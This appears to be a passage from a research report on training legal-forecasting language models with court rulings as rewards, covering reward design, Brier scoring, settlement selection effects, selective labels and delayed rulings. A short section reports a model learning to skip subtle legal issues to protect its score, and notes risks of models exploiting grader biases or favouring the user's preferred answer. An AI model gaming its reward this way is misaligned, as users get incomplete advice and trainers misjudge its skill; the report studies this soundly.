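For statutory non-prosecution, the paper argues that the model tried the right label so rarely that there was almost nothing to reinforce. If all eight answers to a case recommend prosecution, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The training reward stayed near 0.45 however many statutory cases the set contained. Always giving the statutory non-prosecution label would have earned 0.595 on the 55 percent set, so the model hadn't learned even that shortcut.

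However, the untrained model's recall was higher for statutory decisions, at 0.27, than for the other two kinds. If its correct answers were spread evenly across similar training cases, a group of eight answers would contain at least one correct answer 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.73⁸). The explanation works only if the model nearly always recognized an easy quarter of the cases and almost never recognized the rest. Counting the correct answers in each group of eight would distinguish these two patterns, which average recall can't do.

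### How much the changed mix explains

Non-prosecution made up 75 to 85 percent of every training set. The test set kept the mix found in published decisions, where prosecution dominates. The scores imply that only about 13 or 14 percent of the test cases ended in non-prosecution, and 2 or 3 percent in a finding of insufficient evidence. A model that had correctly learned how common each outcome was in training would predict non-prosecution far too often on the test set.

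The effect on precision is large. On these estimates, the model that found 91 percent of the insufficient-evidence cases also gave that label wrongly to about 27 percent of the others. With the same two rates in a set where 55 percent of cases had insufficient evidence, its precision would be

(0.55 × 0.91) / (0.55 × 0.91 + 0.45 × 0.27) = 0.80

So the same behavior could look good on the training mix and terrible on the test mix. The true figure for the training mix was probably lower, because the kinds of non-prosecution are easy to confuse.

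Psychologists have a measure, d′, that separates how well someone recognizes a thing from how readily they report it:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the model is guessing, and higher values mean better recognition. For the label "insufficient evidence", a rough calculation from the published scores gives a d′ of about 2.0 both before and after training. The model became much more likely to give the label but no better at recognizing when it applied. This supports Lu and colleagues' view that the model learned a label preference, but also suggests that the collapse in precision came mostly from the mismatch rather than from lost skill.

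For the other two outcomes, d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.3 on discretionary decisions but fell from about 2.1 to 1.6 on statutory ones, so the statutory model actually got worse at its task.

The set with 500 cases of each outcome supports the same conclusion. It raised F1 from 0.34 to 0.45 for insufficient evidence and from 0.22 to 0.29 for discretionary decisions, but lowered it from 0.33 to 0.20 for statutory ones. Accuracy across all test decisions fell from 86 to 81 percent. Lu and colleagues conclude that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't teach distinctions that carry over to new cases. That seems correct for statutory non-prosecution but too strong for the other two.

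A training set with the natural mix of outcomes would have been a useful control, but it would have allowed a different shortcut. A model that always recommended prosecution would be right in about 86 percent of cases, so it could earn a high reward without identifying any of the suspects whom prosecutors should let go.

The results are less certain for two other reasons. Experts removed wording from the test cases that gave away the decision. If such wording remained in the training cases, the model may have learned to rely on hints that were missing from the test. The model was also trained only once on each training set, and the results were erratic. The model trained with 40 percent insufficient-evidence cases got 47 percent of all test decisions right, while the one trained with 55 percent got 67 percent right.

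Model size alone doesn't explain the difficulty in learning these distinctions. LegalOne, a legal model from the same Qwen3-8B family, was trained further on legal text and worked examples before reinforcement learning. It reached an F1 of 0.55 on statutory decisions, although it got fewer decisions right overall than plain Qwen3-8B. A model that already knows the statutory exemptions is more likely to try the right answer, which the reward can then reinforce.

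### Rewarding the issues as well as the order

Lee, On and colleagues (2025) compared an outcome reward with one that included a process reward, a signal for the quality of the reasoning, in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. They used a language model to turn each of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into a tree of issues. In one case, where a family sued an insurer over a death, the top of the tree is the claim that the insurer must pay. The next level contains the conditions that the death was sudden, fortuitous and caused by something external, and the level below contains questions such as whether the person choked or died of an existing illness. Each point in the tree records a party's argument and the court's conclusion on it.

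An answer can earn 10 points: five for the correct final order, two for raising the issues the court considered, and three for reaching the court's conclusions on them. If there are six issues, raising one earns 0.33 points and deciding it as the court did earns another 0.5. Two groups of lawyers applied this scheme to the same answers and agreed closely. The best AI graders agreed with the lawyers reasonably well but were more lenient, sometimes accepting a similar legal concept in place of the right one.

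Lee and colleagues then trained two copies of Gemma-3-4B. One received points only for the correct final order, and the other received the full issue-tree score.

| Model | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 4.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B, final-order reward | 4.31 |
| Gemma-3-4B, issue-tree reward | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B, untrained | 4.82 |

Half of the score in the table is for reasoning, which favors the copy trained on issue trees. The final orders are a fairer comparison, and that copy did better on them too, even though the other copy was trained only on final orders.

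Partial credit may explain this just as well as any deeper effect of good reasoning. When all eight answers to a hard case get the final order wrong, a final-order reward scores them all the same, while the issue tree still gives credit to an answer that handled the cause of death correctly. That would help with the problem Lu and colleagues describe for statutory non-prosecution, and they also suggest rewarding the reasoning.

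Training with the issue-tree reward made the model raise fewer of the issues that the court had considered. Lee and colleagues found that deciding an issue wrongly harms the conclusion above it more than leaving the issue out, so the model apparently learned to avoid subtle issues. An adviser trained this way might tell the delivery company about its control over working hours but skip the harder question of whether drivers could refuse a shift. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents improved both its coverage of issues and its conclusions, so combining these materials with the training might work better.

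The comparison used only one training run for each reward and excluded disputes in which judges have discretion over the amount of damages. The case facts came from the finished judgments, which can leak the result. Despite these limits, it is still the best available evidence that rewarding a model for matching final orders is a poor way to teach it even to match them.

### What a probability score would change

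All of these experiments rewarded a model for naming the right outcome rather than scoring its probability estimates with a proper scoring rule. Using such a rule changes what the model can gain by looking closely at a case.

Suppose companies win 90 percent of a certain type of dispute with drivers. Their chance of winning is 58 percent in the fifth of these disputes where the company sets the drivers' hours, and 98 percent in the rest.

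| What the model has learned | Right-or-wrong reward (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Companies win 90 percent | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Which disputes are close | 0.90 | 0.064 |

With a right-or-wrong reward, the best answer is "the company wins" in both groups, so the model gains nothing by learning that working hours matter. The Brier score does reward learning this. The difference between 98 and 58 percent may be the main thing a company wants to know when deciding whether to use these contracts.

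Scoring probabilities also lets the model learn more from unusual cases. If the model predicts a win for the drivers in only 5 percent of its answers, a group of eight answers has about a one in three chance of including such a prediction. When the drivers win, the model learns nothing from the roughly two thirds of groups without one. If the answers give probabilities instead, the eight will nearly always differ at least slightly, so some will score higher than others after almost every ruling.

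Probabilities can be corrected for a changed mix as well. Suppose a model trained on a set with 55 percent insufficient-evidence cases gives a new case an 80 percent chance of being one, which is odds of 4 to 1. If such cases make up only 2.5 percent of the real mix, the corrected odds are

4 × (0.025 / 0.975) / (0.55 / 0.45) = 0.084

This is a probability of about 8 percent. The correction requires a probability rather than a bare label, and it assumes that cases of each kind look the same in both mixes and that the original probability was well calibrated.

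Most of the reward would still come from learning the base rate. In the table, learning that companies usually win accounts for about 86 percent of the improvement in the Brier score. The model might also tell the close disputes apart by a clue with no legal relevance, such as which law firm represents the drivers. A probability score rewards any distinction that predicts rulings, even one a judge could not give as a reason.

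### Combining the rewards

A developer could therefore use the ruling to score the conclusion, a rubric to score the reasoning, and users' ratings to score only how clear the answer is:

R = −(p − y)² + a × reasoning + b × clarity

Here p is the forecast, y is the ruling, and a and b are weights. As with any bonus added to a Brier reward, the reasoning and clarity scores must not depend on p. That condition is easy to break. For example, a rubric that gives points for "reaches a firm conclusion" would push the model's forecasts towards 0 or 100 percent.

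JPO's consistency reward violates an equivalent condition for sentencing, because it gives a higher reward for a common sentence regardless of what the court decided. This reward seems to help on average, since removing it lowered the sentence score from 0.536 to 0.497. But most cases are fairly typical, and an adviser is most useful when the client's case is unusual.

Trainers could reward reasoning without having to define good legal prose by splitting each case into a tree of issues. The model would give a probability for each issue, such as whether the court will find that the company controlled the drivers' hours, and trainers would score it against the court's conclusion. One judgment would then supply several labels, though none for issues the court didn't reach. The model could give a subtle issue a 50 percent chance instead of having to decide it or leave it out. But it could still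 avoid hard issues unless trainers specified the issues themselves or rewarded it separately for finding them.

A grader must also check what the probabilities leave out, such as whether the cited statute supports the argument. Lee and colleagues used different AI graders for training and testing, which makes it harder for a model to score well by exploiting one grader's biases. Even a correct explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. JPO's models responded better to changes in decisive facts after training, but some failures remained, so even a model that gives good explanations needs to be tested by changing those facts.

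A comprehension test would be a safer way to measure clarity than a rating. Readers could see the explanation without the model's probability and then estimate the company's chance of winning. If the model's probability is 35 percent and readers estimate 60 percent, the explanation is misleading, even if they liked it.

The experiments support adding process rewards, but no published study appears to have tested them together with a proper scoring rule for the conclusion and user ratings that cover only clarity.

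### The missing test of sycophancy

The models in these experiments read case summaries, with no client hoping for a particular answer. The results therefore don't show whether an outcome reward makes a model less biased towards the answer its user wants on legal questions, which was the reason for proposing the reward. No published study appears to have tested this.

To run the experiment, researchers would train one copy of a model on users' ratings of its legal assessments and another on rulings in the same disputes, using a proper scoring rule for the rulings. They would then give both copies the side-swap test on new disputes, along with a copy that had neither kind of training, to measure how much of the lean was there from the start.

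A third copy of the model should learn from rulings while reading the clients' own accounts, with the company asking in some disputes and the drivers in others. Neutral summaries don't reveal who is asking, so favoring the user would not reduce the model's reward.

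## Which disputes end in a ruling

A model trained on rulings learns nothing from disputes that settle or never reach a court. Parties decide whether to settle partly by how strong the claim looks, so the disputes that end in a ruling are not a random sample of all disputes. Researchers call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

### Why close cases go to trial

The best-known account of this process comes from Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Their model places every dispute at a point y on a line. For the drivers, y could stand for how much control the company has over their work. The legal standard is another point on the line, y*. If y is at or above y*, the court will find that the drivers were employees. If y is below y*, the company will win. The parties know the standard, but they don't know exactly where their own dispute lies, so each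 side estimates its position with some error:

plaintiff's estimate: y_p = y + ε_p

defendant's estimate: y_d = y + ε_d

The errors ε_p and ε_d are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each side knows that its estimate may be off, so it calculates the probability that the plaintiff will win instead of assuming the outcome. The plaintiff calculates P_p, and the defendant calculates P_d.

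Let J be the amount at stake, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S their combined cost of settling. In the model, the parties go to trial when

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

The right side is what the parties would together save by settling, as a share of the amount at stake. Suppose a driver claims $60,000 and settling would save each party $9,000, which makes the right side 18,000 / 60,000 = 0.30. The driver puts the chance of winning at 0.50, and the company puts it at 0.16. The driver won't accept less than 0.50 × 60,000 − 9,000 = $21,000, and the company won't pay more than 0.16 × 60,000 + 9,000 = $18,600. No payment is acceptable to both, so they go to court.

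Those two probabilities come from an illustration in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025). The plaintiff's estimate lies on the legal standard, so half of the bell curve is above it. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, which leaves 16 percent of the curve above the standard and a gap of 34 points. If both estimates move down by two standard deviations, the plaintiff puts the chance of winning the case at about 2 percent and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 0.1 percent. The parties still disagree about the facts by the same amount, but their probabilities are only about 2 points apart, so they settle. Very strong claims settle for the same reason, so trials are mostly about close cases.

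The more accurate the parties' estimates, the closer a dispute must be to the standard to reach trial. About half of these very close disputes lie on each side of it, so the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50 percent wherever the standard is. Priest and Klein argued this with graphs, and Lee and Klerman (2016) later proved it. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, point out that if the law changes in plaintiffs' favor, more of the claims they would win may settle, so their win rate at trial needn't rise. At that limit, a model couldn't infer where employment law sets the standard from drivers' win rate at trial alone.

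The 50 percent prediction also assumes that both sides have equal stakes. A driver may have one claim to lose, while the company may have to reclassify two hundred drivers. The company will pay more to settle claims it might lose and go to trial mainly on those it expects to win, so drivers should win less than half of the trials. Klerman and Lee describe weak support for this from Daniel Kessler and colleagues, who found that plaintiffs' win rates were 3.8 percent lower where the defendant had more at stake, a result of borderline statistical significance.

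### When one side knows more

Many later models assume that one side has information the other lacks. For example, the company may know from its app's records how closely it directs its drivers. Suppose half of the companies would lose at trial with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the drivers can't tell which kind they face. The stakes and costs are the same as before. A driver demands $55,000 and refuses to bargain. A company with the weaker case expects a trial to cost it 0.8 × 60,000 + 9,000 = $57,000 more than the basic cost of settling, so it pays. A company with the stronger case expects a trial to cost it only $21,000 more, so it goes to court. Because only companies with the stronger case go to trial, drivers win a fifth of the trials, although they would win half if every dispute were tried.

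In this model the tried cases aren't close, and the better-informed side usually wins them. Shavell (1996) showed in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* that models of this kind can produce any plaintiff win rate at trial, whatever the win rate would have been in the settled cases had they been tried. Gelbach (2016) found that, under certain conditions, the rule Priest and Klein used for going to trial can also produce any win rate at trial. Trainers therefore can't infer the win rate among all disputes from the win rate among rulings without knowing why the others settled.

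The two theories predict different win rates as trials become rarer. Waldfogel writes in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* that win rates should approach 50 percent if trials result from differing estimates. If trials result from one side's private information, win rates should approach 0 or 100 percent, because the informed party goes to trial only when it expects to win. Chang and Hubbard tested these predictions on about half a million observations from Taiwan's civil courts. The results favored Priest and Klein's theory of differing estimates, but Chang and Hubbard call them suggestive, not conclusive.

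Klerman and Lee are more skeptical of the 50 percent figure because nearly all studies find a different win rate at trial. However, both theories imply that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, and this matters most for training.

### The evidence on settled cases

Testing for selection requires a way to find out how settled cases would have ended. Klerman and Lee say that perhaps the best test is a study of medical malpractice by David Studdert and Michelle Mello. Experts read the files of both settled and litigated claims and assessed whether a medical error had occurred. Ten percent of the claims involving an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the others. Training a model only on the trials would therefore overrepresent cases in which the doctor made no error.

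Thirteenth-century England provided a more unusual test of whether litigated cases differ from settled ones. Victims could prosecute crimes privately and settle with the accused, until judges began to ignore the settlements and ask juries for verdicts anyway. The parties didn't expect this at first, so juries decided cases that both sides had believed were over. Klerman and Lee report that 82 percent of defendants in the litigated cases were guilty, compared with 37 percent in the settled ones. The direction of the difference is uncertain, because the article later describes the prosecutors' win rate at trial as low, but the 45-point gap is too large to be chance.

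Lawyers in New York City file confidential closing statements, which include settlement amounts, for cases in which their fee depends on the result. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) used these statements and found that the average settlement was very close to the average judgment, counting the cases that plaintiffs lost. Settlements and judgments also had very similar distributions. This could mean that there was little or no selection in which disputes reached judgment, but the paper also showed that versions of the standard models, all of which involve selection, could fit the same data.

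Selection also depends on who is suing and for how much. Leandra Lederman found that U.S. Tax Court disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial, as the formula predicts when J rises faster than costs. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997), Theodore Eisenberg and Henry Farber studied more than 200,000 federal civil cases and found that individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than corporate ones and won less often. They attribute this to individuals varying more in how willing they are to litigate. Training data drawn from drivers' suits would thus overrepresent determined drivers, whose claims may be weaker than average.

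Priest and Klein overestimated how strong selection is. They knew that only about 1 percent of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99 percent settled. But judges also resolve many cases on motions, for example when the important facts aren't in dispute and no trial is needed. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at about two thirds in the United States and often 20 percent or lower elsewhere. There are therefore more rulings to use as training labels than the trial rate suggests. Lower settlement rates also imply that parties predict rulings less accurately than Priest and Klein thought. Win rates should therefore stay some way from the 50 percent limit and still contain information about the law and the quality of claims.

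A study of employment discrimination suits suggests that settlement doesn't filter out every difference in the quality of claims. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned that workers bring weaker claims in a recession, when they can't easily find another job. They found that the win rate at trial fell in recessions, whereas it would have stayed the same if settlement had filtered out the difference.

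A win rate can't show whether cases were close, because a 50 percent rate could come from cases that were all certain wins or certain losses. Stiglitz tried to avoid this problem by using the Supreme Court model's forecasts instead of the results. The model gave reversal an average chance of about 65 percent, and few cases looked hopeless for either side. Stiglitz sees this as broad support for Priest and Klein, and attributes the average above 50 percent to the justices' tendency to choose cases they want to reverse.

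The forecasts are weaker evidence than this suggests. A model that can't tell cases apart also gives them all middling probabilities, so some cases may have been less close than the forecasts implied. The model was right every time it was at least 75 percent confident, which hints that those cases were clearer than its probabilities indicated. Its input also included the hearing transcripts, which didn't exist when the parties had to decide whether to settle. Stiglitz suggests a better test, which is to forecast both the disputes that reached the Supreme Court and those that ended earlier, using only information available for both.

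### What missing disputes do to a win rate

The malpractice figures can show the size of the problem for the drivers. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a claim against a delivery company. Of these claims, 600 are strong, with a 90 percent chance of winning in court, and 400 are weak, with a 30 percent chance. Suppose also that 10 percent of the strong claims and 23 percent of the weak ones go to trial. The table shows the expected numbers.

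| Claims | Number | Wins if courts tried all | Trials | Wins at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 540 | 60 | 54 |
| Weak | 400 | 120 | 92 | 27.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 152 | 81.6 (53.7%) |

Drivers win 53.7 percent of the trials but would win 66 percent of all the disputes if every one went to trial. Someone reading only the judgments would therefore overestimate how often the companies' arrangements are lawful.

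Reweighting corrects this by having each tried case also represent similar cases that settled. Ten percent of strong claims went to trial, so each strong claim tried counts 1 / 0.10 = 10 times. For weak claims the share was 23 percent, so each one tried counts 1 / 0.23 = 4.35 times. The weighted wins add up to 54 × 10 + 27.6 × 4.35 = 660 out of 1,000 claims, which matches the true rate of 66 percent.

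To weight rulings so that they represent all claims, trainers need to know how many claims of each kind existed, including those that settled. Court filings show how many suits began, but not how many disputes ended before anyone sued. The weights can also make the estimate unstable. If only 1 percent of strong claims went to trial, each ruling on a strong claim would count 100 times, and one eccentric judge could noticeably shift the result.

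### Average win rates and individual forecasts

Selection may distort the average win rate without distorting the forecast the delivery company wants for its own contracts. In the table, drivers with strong claims win 54 of 60 trials, or 90 percent, and those with weak claims win 30 percent. A model that can tell the two kinds of claim apart will learn both figures correctly from the trials alone. Reweighting the rewards would change how much each kind counts in training, but not the best forecast for either.

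The average still matters when a question contains few facts, because a model then relies on the base rate, as Stiglitz's model apparently did. Here the base rate among rulings is more than 12 points too low for drivers. Selection also makes a model look less accurate. An ideal forecaster would have a Brier score of about 0.16 on the tried claims but 0.14 on all 1,000, because claims that are hard to predict make up a larger share of those tried.

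The individual forecasts go wrong when the parties base their decision to settle on facts the model can't see. Suppose that in half of the strong claims, the company has an internal message in which a manager admits that the drivers are effectively employees. These drivers would certainly win in court once the message came out. The other strong claims have an 80 percent chance of winning, so the average is still 90 percent. The company knows about the messages and wants to settle those claims, so only 4 percent of them go to trial, compared with 16 percent of the other strong claims.

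The trial rate for strong claims is still 10 percent overall, but the 60 trials now consist of 12 with a message and 48 without. Drivers win 12 + 38.4 = 50.4 of them, or 84 percent. If the model reads only the drivers' complaints, which don't mention the messages, it will learn to give strong claims an 84 percent chance instead of 90. Reweighting by the strength of the complaint can't correct this, and gives an overall win rate of 62.4 percent instead of 66.

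Testing on more rulings wouldn't reveal the error either. Drivers with strong complaints would win 84 percent of the new trials too, so the model would look perfectly calibrated. Reweighting works only if the recorded facts explain which cases went to trial, apart from chance. That is doubtful in litigation, where lawyers negotiate based on documents and witnesses that may never appear in a public file.

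### Rulings nobody publishes and targets nobody chose

Some disputes that end in a decision can still be missing from the training data. U.S. federal appeals courts label most of their decisions "unpublished", which means the decisions don't bind later courts. Many are still available online, but they tend to be short, so a collection of fully reasoned opinions will leave most of them out. Trial judges also decide many motions in brief orders. Many companies' contracts require disputes to go to private arbitrators, whose decisions the public seldom sees.

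Judges have more reason to explain themselves when a case is hard. A claim with a 30 percent chance of winning is harder to decide than one with a 90 percent chance, so suppose judges write full opinions for 20 percent of the strong driver claims in the table and half of the weak ones. The collection would then contain 12 strong claims and 46 weak ones, and the drivers' win rate would fall again, from 53.7 to 42.4 percent. Researchers can add to the problem when they choose texts. For example, Nay chose the most extensive discussions of fiduciary duty, which probably favored disputed points over obvious ones.

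Before a regulator rules, an official chooses whom to target. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, studied what happens when a biased official decides which cases get a label. In their basic setup, the more biased the official is against a group, the more a model trained on those labels favors that group.

Suppose a labor agency distrusts delivery companies and investigates them on little evidence, but investigates cleaning companies only when it has strong evidence. It might find violations in 30 percent of its delivery cases and 80 percent of its cleaning cases, even if both industries break the law equally often. A model trained on the agency's decisions, without seeing the evidence that prompted each investigation, would rate delivery companies as more law-abiding. If the trainers instead recorded every company the agency left alone as lawful, the model could rate cleaning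 companies as more law-abiding, because most of their violations would go unrecorded.

An agency with few staff may also pursue only cases it is almost sure to win. Hardly any of its rulings would then involve lawful conduct, much as hardly any of the Chinese criminal judgments are acquittals. A model that predicts the agency will win nearly every case would greatly overestimate how likely it is that a company nobody has investigated has broken the law.

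Some questions never produce a ruling because the answer is obvious. A restaurant that calls a plumber to fix a sink has not hired an employee, so nobody sues over it. At the other extreme, a company that sets its drivers' hours, owns their vans and forbids them to work for anyone else may settle as soon as one complains. A model trained only on rulings has to extrapolate to both. If contractor disputes in court go either way about half the time, the model may be needlessly cautious about the plumber and overstate the second company's chances. Reweighting the rulings can't help, because they don't include the kinds of case that never go to trial.

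Language models learn about easy cases from statutes, official guidance and textbooks in their pre-training text. Training on close disputes might weaken this knowledge by rewarding forecasts near 50 percent, but no published study appears to have measured whether it does. Trainers also cannot treat the absence of lawsuits as proof that conduct is lawful. Drivers, for example, may not sue because they do not know their rights, cannot afford a lawyer or fear losing their work.

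### The selective-labels problem

Machine learning researchers met the same difficulty in decisions about bail. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, researchers can later see whether the defendant returned to court, but they can't see what a jailed defendant would have done. An earlier human decision therefore determines which cases have a label, a situation Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Doctors already knew a version of it as verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles whether they are ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites medical research on it from 1983.

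Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a way to compare an algorithm with judges without guessing the missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 percent of defendants and a strict one releases 70 percent. Researchers start with the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know. The algorithm then "jails" those it rates riskiest until 70 percent of the lenient judge's defendants remain released. If these people return to court at a higher rate than those the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better. The comparison is fair if both judges saw similar defendants, which is likely when courts assign cases more or less at random.

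Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used such differences between judges, among other methods, to estimate what an algorithm could achieve. In one simulation, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Evaluation is therefore possible even with selective labels, provided that something close to chance affects which cases get a label.

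Litigation may offer something similar. If a court assigns suits to judges at random and some judges push the parties harder to settle, the other judges will rule on a wider range of disputes. Researchers could check whether a model's forecasts remain accurate on that wider range. But the judge who influences settlement usually decides the case too, so a difference in results might come from how the judges rule rather than from which disputes reach a ruling. Bail doesn't have this complication, because the judge who releases a defendant doesn't decide whether the defendant returns to court.

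A deployed legal model could also change the sample of rulings by changing who settles. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this effect for decisions such as loans and bail.

### Bounds

When the parties act on facts that nobody recorded, researchers can still calculate upper and lower bounds on an AI's error. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains this with small loans. Repayment records show whether a loan officer was right to approve an application that the AI would have rejected, but no such record exists when the officer rejected an application that the AI would have approved. The lower bound assumes that all of these rejected applicants would have repaid, and the upper bound assumes that all would have defaulted. The range between the bounds widens as the number of these applicants grows.

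Of the 1,000 driver claims, 848 had no trial, and drivers won 81.6 of the rest. Their true win rate would be 8.2 percent if they would have lost all 848 and 93 percent if they would have won them all. The right answer must lie in that range, but the range is too wide to be of much use to the company.

Assumptions can narrow the range. Priest and Klein's model suggests that settled claims are clearer than tried ones, so trainers might assume that the settled strong claims would have won at least 90 percent of the time and the settled weak ones at most 30 percent. That shrinks the range to between 57 and 71 percent. But the assumption could be wrong if one side has private information. A company that knows a weak-looking complaint is sound will hurry to settle it, and the settled weak-looking claims would then have won more often than the tried ones.

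Bounds are most useful for deciding what to investigate next. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives bounds on the worst outcomes in a population and ranks the missing outcomes by how much precision each would add for its cost. For the drivers, the settled strong claims would be an obvious place to start, since they make up 540 of the 848 missing results.

### Random audits

The surest way to avoid selection bias is to choose cases at random. The IRS's National Research Program does this by auditing a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. The IRS samples some groups more heavily than others, but it sets the probabilities itself, so it knows exactly how to weight each audit. Facts that only the taxpayer knows can't affect which returns are chosen. The audits also cover returns that would never have raised suspicion, including obviously correct ones.

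An audit result used as a training label reflects the tax agency's view, not a court's. Auditors miss some income, and a taxpayer who disagrees with an auditor may pay anyway because a lawyer would cost more than the extra tax. A labor agency could inspect delivery companies at random, just as a tax agency can audit taxpayers at random.

Courts can't choose cases for trial at random unless they are willing to override settlements, as the thirteenth-century judges did. Trainers could approximate this by paying retired judges to decide a random sample of settled disputes from the full files. If those judges decided as a court would, 100 of the 848 claims without a trial would be enough to estimate the drivers' overall win rate to within about 8 percentage points. The main obstacle is access, since settlements are often confidential and neither side has much reason to share its files.

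### Expert labels for clear cases

Experts can also supply labels for disputes that never happen. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain every relevant fact. One reason is that if experts always treat a certain kind of case the same way, no outcomes exist for the alternative. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as the missing labels where the experts reliably agree and there is reason to think they agree because they know the subject.

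For legal training, employment lawyers could read descriptions of ordinary arrangements without knowing who was asking. If they all said the plumber was a contractor, trainers would record that as the answer. This would give the model examples from the ends of Priest and Klein's line, where courts supply few or none. The lawyers can all agree and still be wrong, so trainers should include some disputes that courts have already decided, preferably recent ones the lawyers haven't heard of, and check how often the lawyers are right.

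Trainers should also test a model on these labels separately from rulings. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates out patients whose chance of recovery nobody can observe because of a treatment decision. It evaluates predictions for them against experts' estimates of what would have happened, and uses standard measures for patients whose outcome is certain. A legal model's scores on rulings and on experts' answers also measure different things, and averaging them would hide a failure on either.

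Expert votes can be misleading labels when a case is close. Suppose ten lawyers each think a company has a 60 percent chance of winning. If they are asked who will win, all ten will choose the company, and a model trained on their votes will learn to predict a near-certain victory. Trainers who want expert labels for close cases should ask for probabilities and check those against rulings too.

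## Rulings that come late, are reversed or are affected by the AI's advice

An employment lawyer can label the plumber's case in minutes, but a court may take years to decide the drivers' case. Before the court rules, the law may change, or the company may act on the AI's forecast in a way that alters the ruling. A higher court may later reverse the decision.

### How long a label takes

U.S. federal courts publish detailed timings. The trial court figures below cover the year to June 2026 and come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. The appeals figures cover the year to September 2025 and come from U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* and, for agency decisions, *Table B-4C*.

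| Interval | Median |
|---|---|
| Civil suit, from filing to its end by any route | 6.9 months |
| Civil suit, from filing to trial | 33.7 months |
| Appeal, from notice of appeal to final decision | 9.9 months |
| Appealed case, from first filing to final appeal decision | 33.9 months |
| Appeal from a federal agency's decision | 13.7 months |

Most suits end quickly because the parties settle or the court dismisses the claim, so the 6.9 months doesn't measure the usual wait for a ruling on whether the drivers were contractors. The wait also varies by region. U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* gives a median appeal time of 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, and 15.9 months in the Second Circuit, which covers New York. Counting from the first filing, the median for appealed cases in the Second Circuit was 48.9 months.

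National medians can jump for reasons unrelated to the speed of the courts. The median for all civil suits was 8.1 months in the year to June 2024, 22.5 a year later and 6.9 a year after that. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* suggests the jump came from a single district in northern Florida, which closed 148,428 suits in the year to September 2025, 42 percent of the national total. Half of those suits had been open for about four years or more, and nearly all probably came from the mass litigation over 3M's military earplugs. A training set of every case closed that year would have been largely about earplugs.

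AI developers release new models much faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 three months later. If someone had sued on the day GPT-5 came out and the case took the median time, it would reach trial in about May 2028. Trainers could still use the ruling by putting the same question to a newer model, provided that its pre-training text ends before the ruling. But the ruling would come too late to fix GPT-5 while people are relying on it.

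### Why early labels mislead

Trainers who don't want to wait might use only the rulings that arrive within a year. Suppose they have 100 questions about delivery companies. Courts answer 40 within the year, mostly in cases where the company obviously controls its drivers, and the company wins 30 percent of these. The other 60 take longer, and the company wins half of them.

| Questions | Number | Company wins |
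|---|---|---|
| Answered within a year | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Answered later | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 42 (42%) |

A model trained on the early rulings would learn a rate of 30 percent instead of 42. If the trainers also recorded every open case as a loss for the company, the rate would be 12 percent. Testing wouldn't reveal either mistake if the trainers handled the test questions the same way.

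The error can also favor the company. A ruling on a motion to dismiss can end a case only if the court rejects the claim. If the court lets the claim go ahead, as happened with some claims in the M&T suit, the case stays open and has no final label. The first final rulings in a group of suits may therefore be mostly wins for defendants.

### Working around the delay

Trainers can avoid the wait by using old cases with an information cutoff. They should choose cases by the date of the ruling rather than the date of the suit. If 100 disputes begin every year and follow the pattern above, each year's rulings include 40 quick ones from new disputes and 60 slow ones from earlier years, so the company's win rate is the correct 42 percent. The method fails when the number of disputes is changing. If suits grow by 20 percent a year and slow rulings take three years longer than quick ones, quick rulings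 are overrepresented and the rate is about 39 percent.

Another remedy comes from online advertising, where a customer may click on an advertisement today and buy the product next week. An advertiser that counts every click without a purchase as a failure will underestimate how well its recent advertisements work. In *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, Olivier Chapelle (2014) jointly estimates the chance that a click will lead to a purchase and how long the purchase will take, so a recent click without a purchase counts as only weak evidence of failure.

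Court cases need a slightly different version, because both wins and losses arrive late. Let p be the company's chance of winning, S_w the share of its wins that take more than a year, and S_l the share of its losses that do. For a case still open after a year, the company's chance is

p × S_w / (p × S_w + (1 − p) × S_l)

In the example, p is 0.42. Thirty of the company's 42 wins and 30 of its 58 losses come late, so S_w is 0.71 and S_l is 0.52. The formula gives 0.50, the true win rate for the late cases. If wins and losses took equally long, the two shares would cancel and the early rate would have been right.

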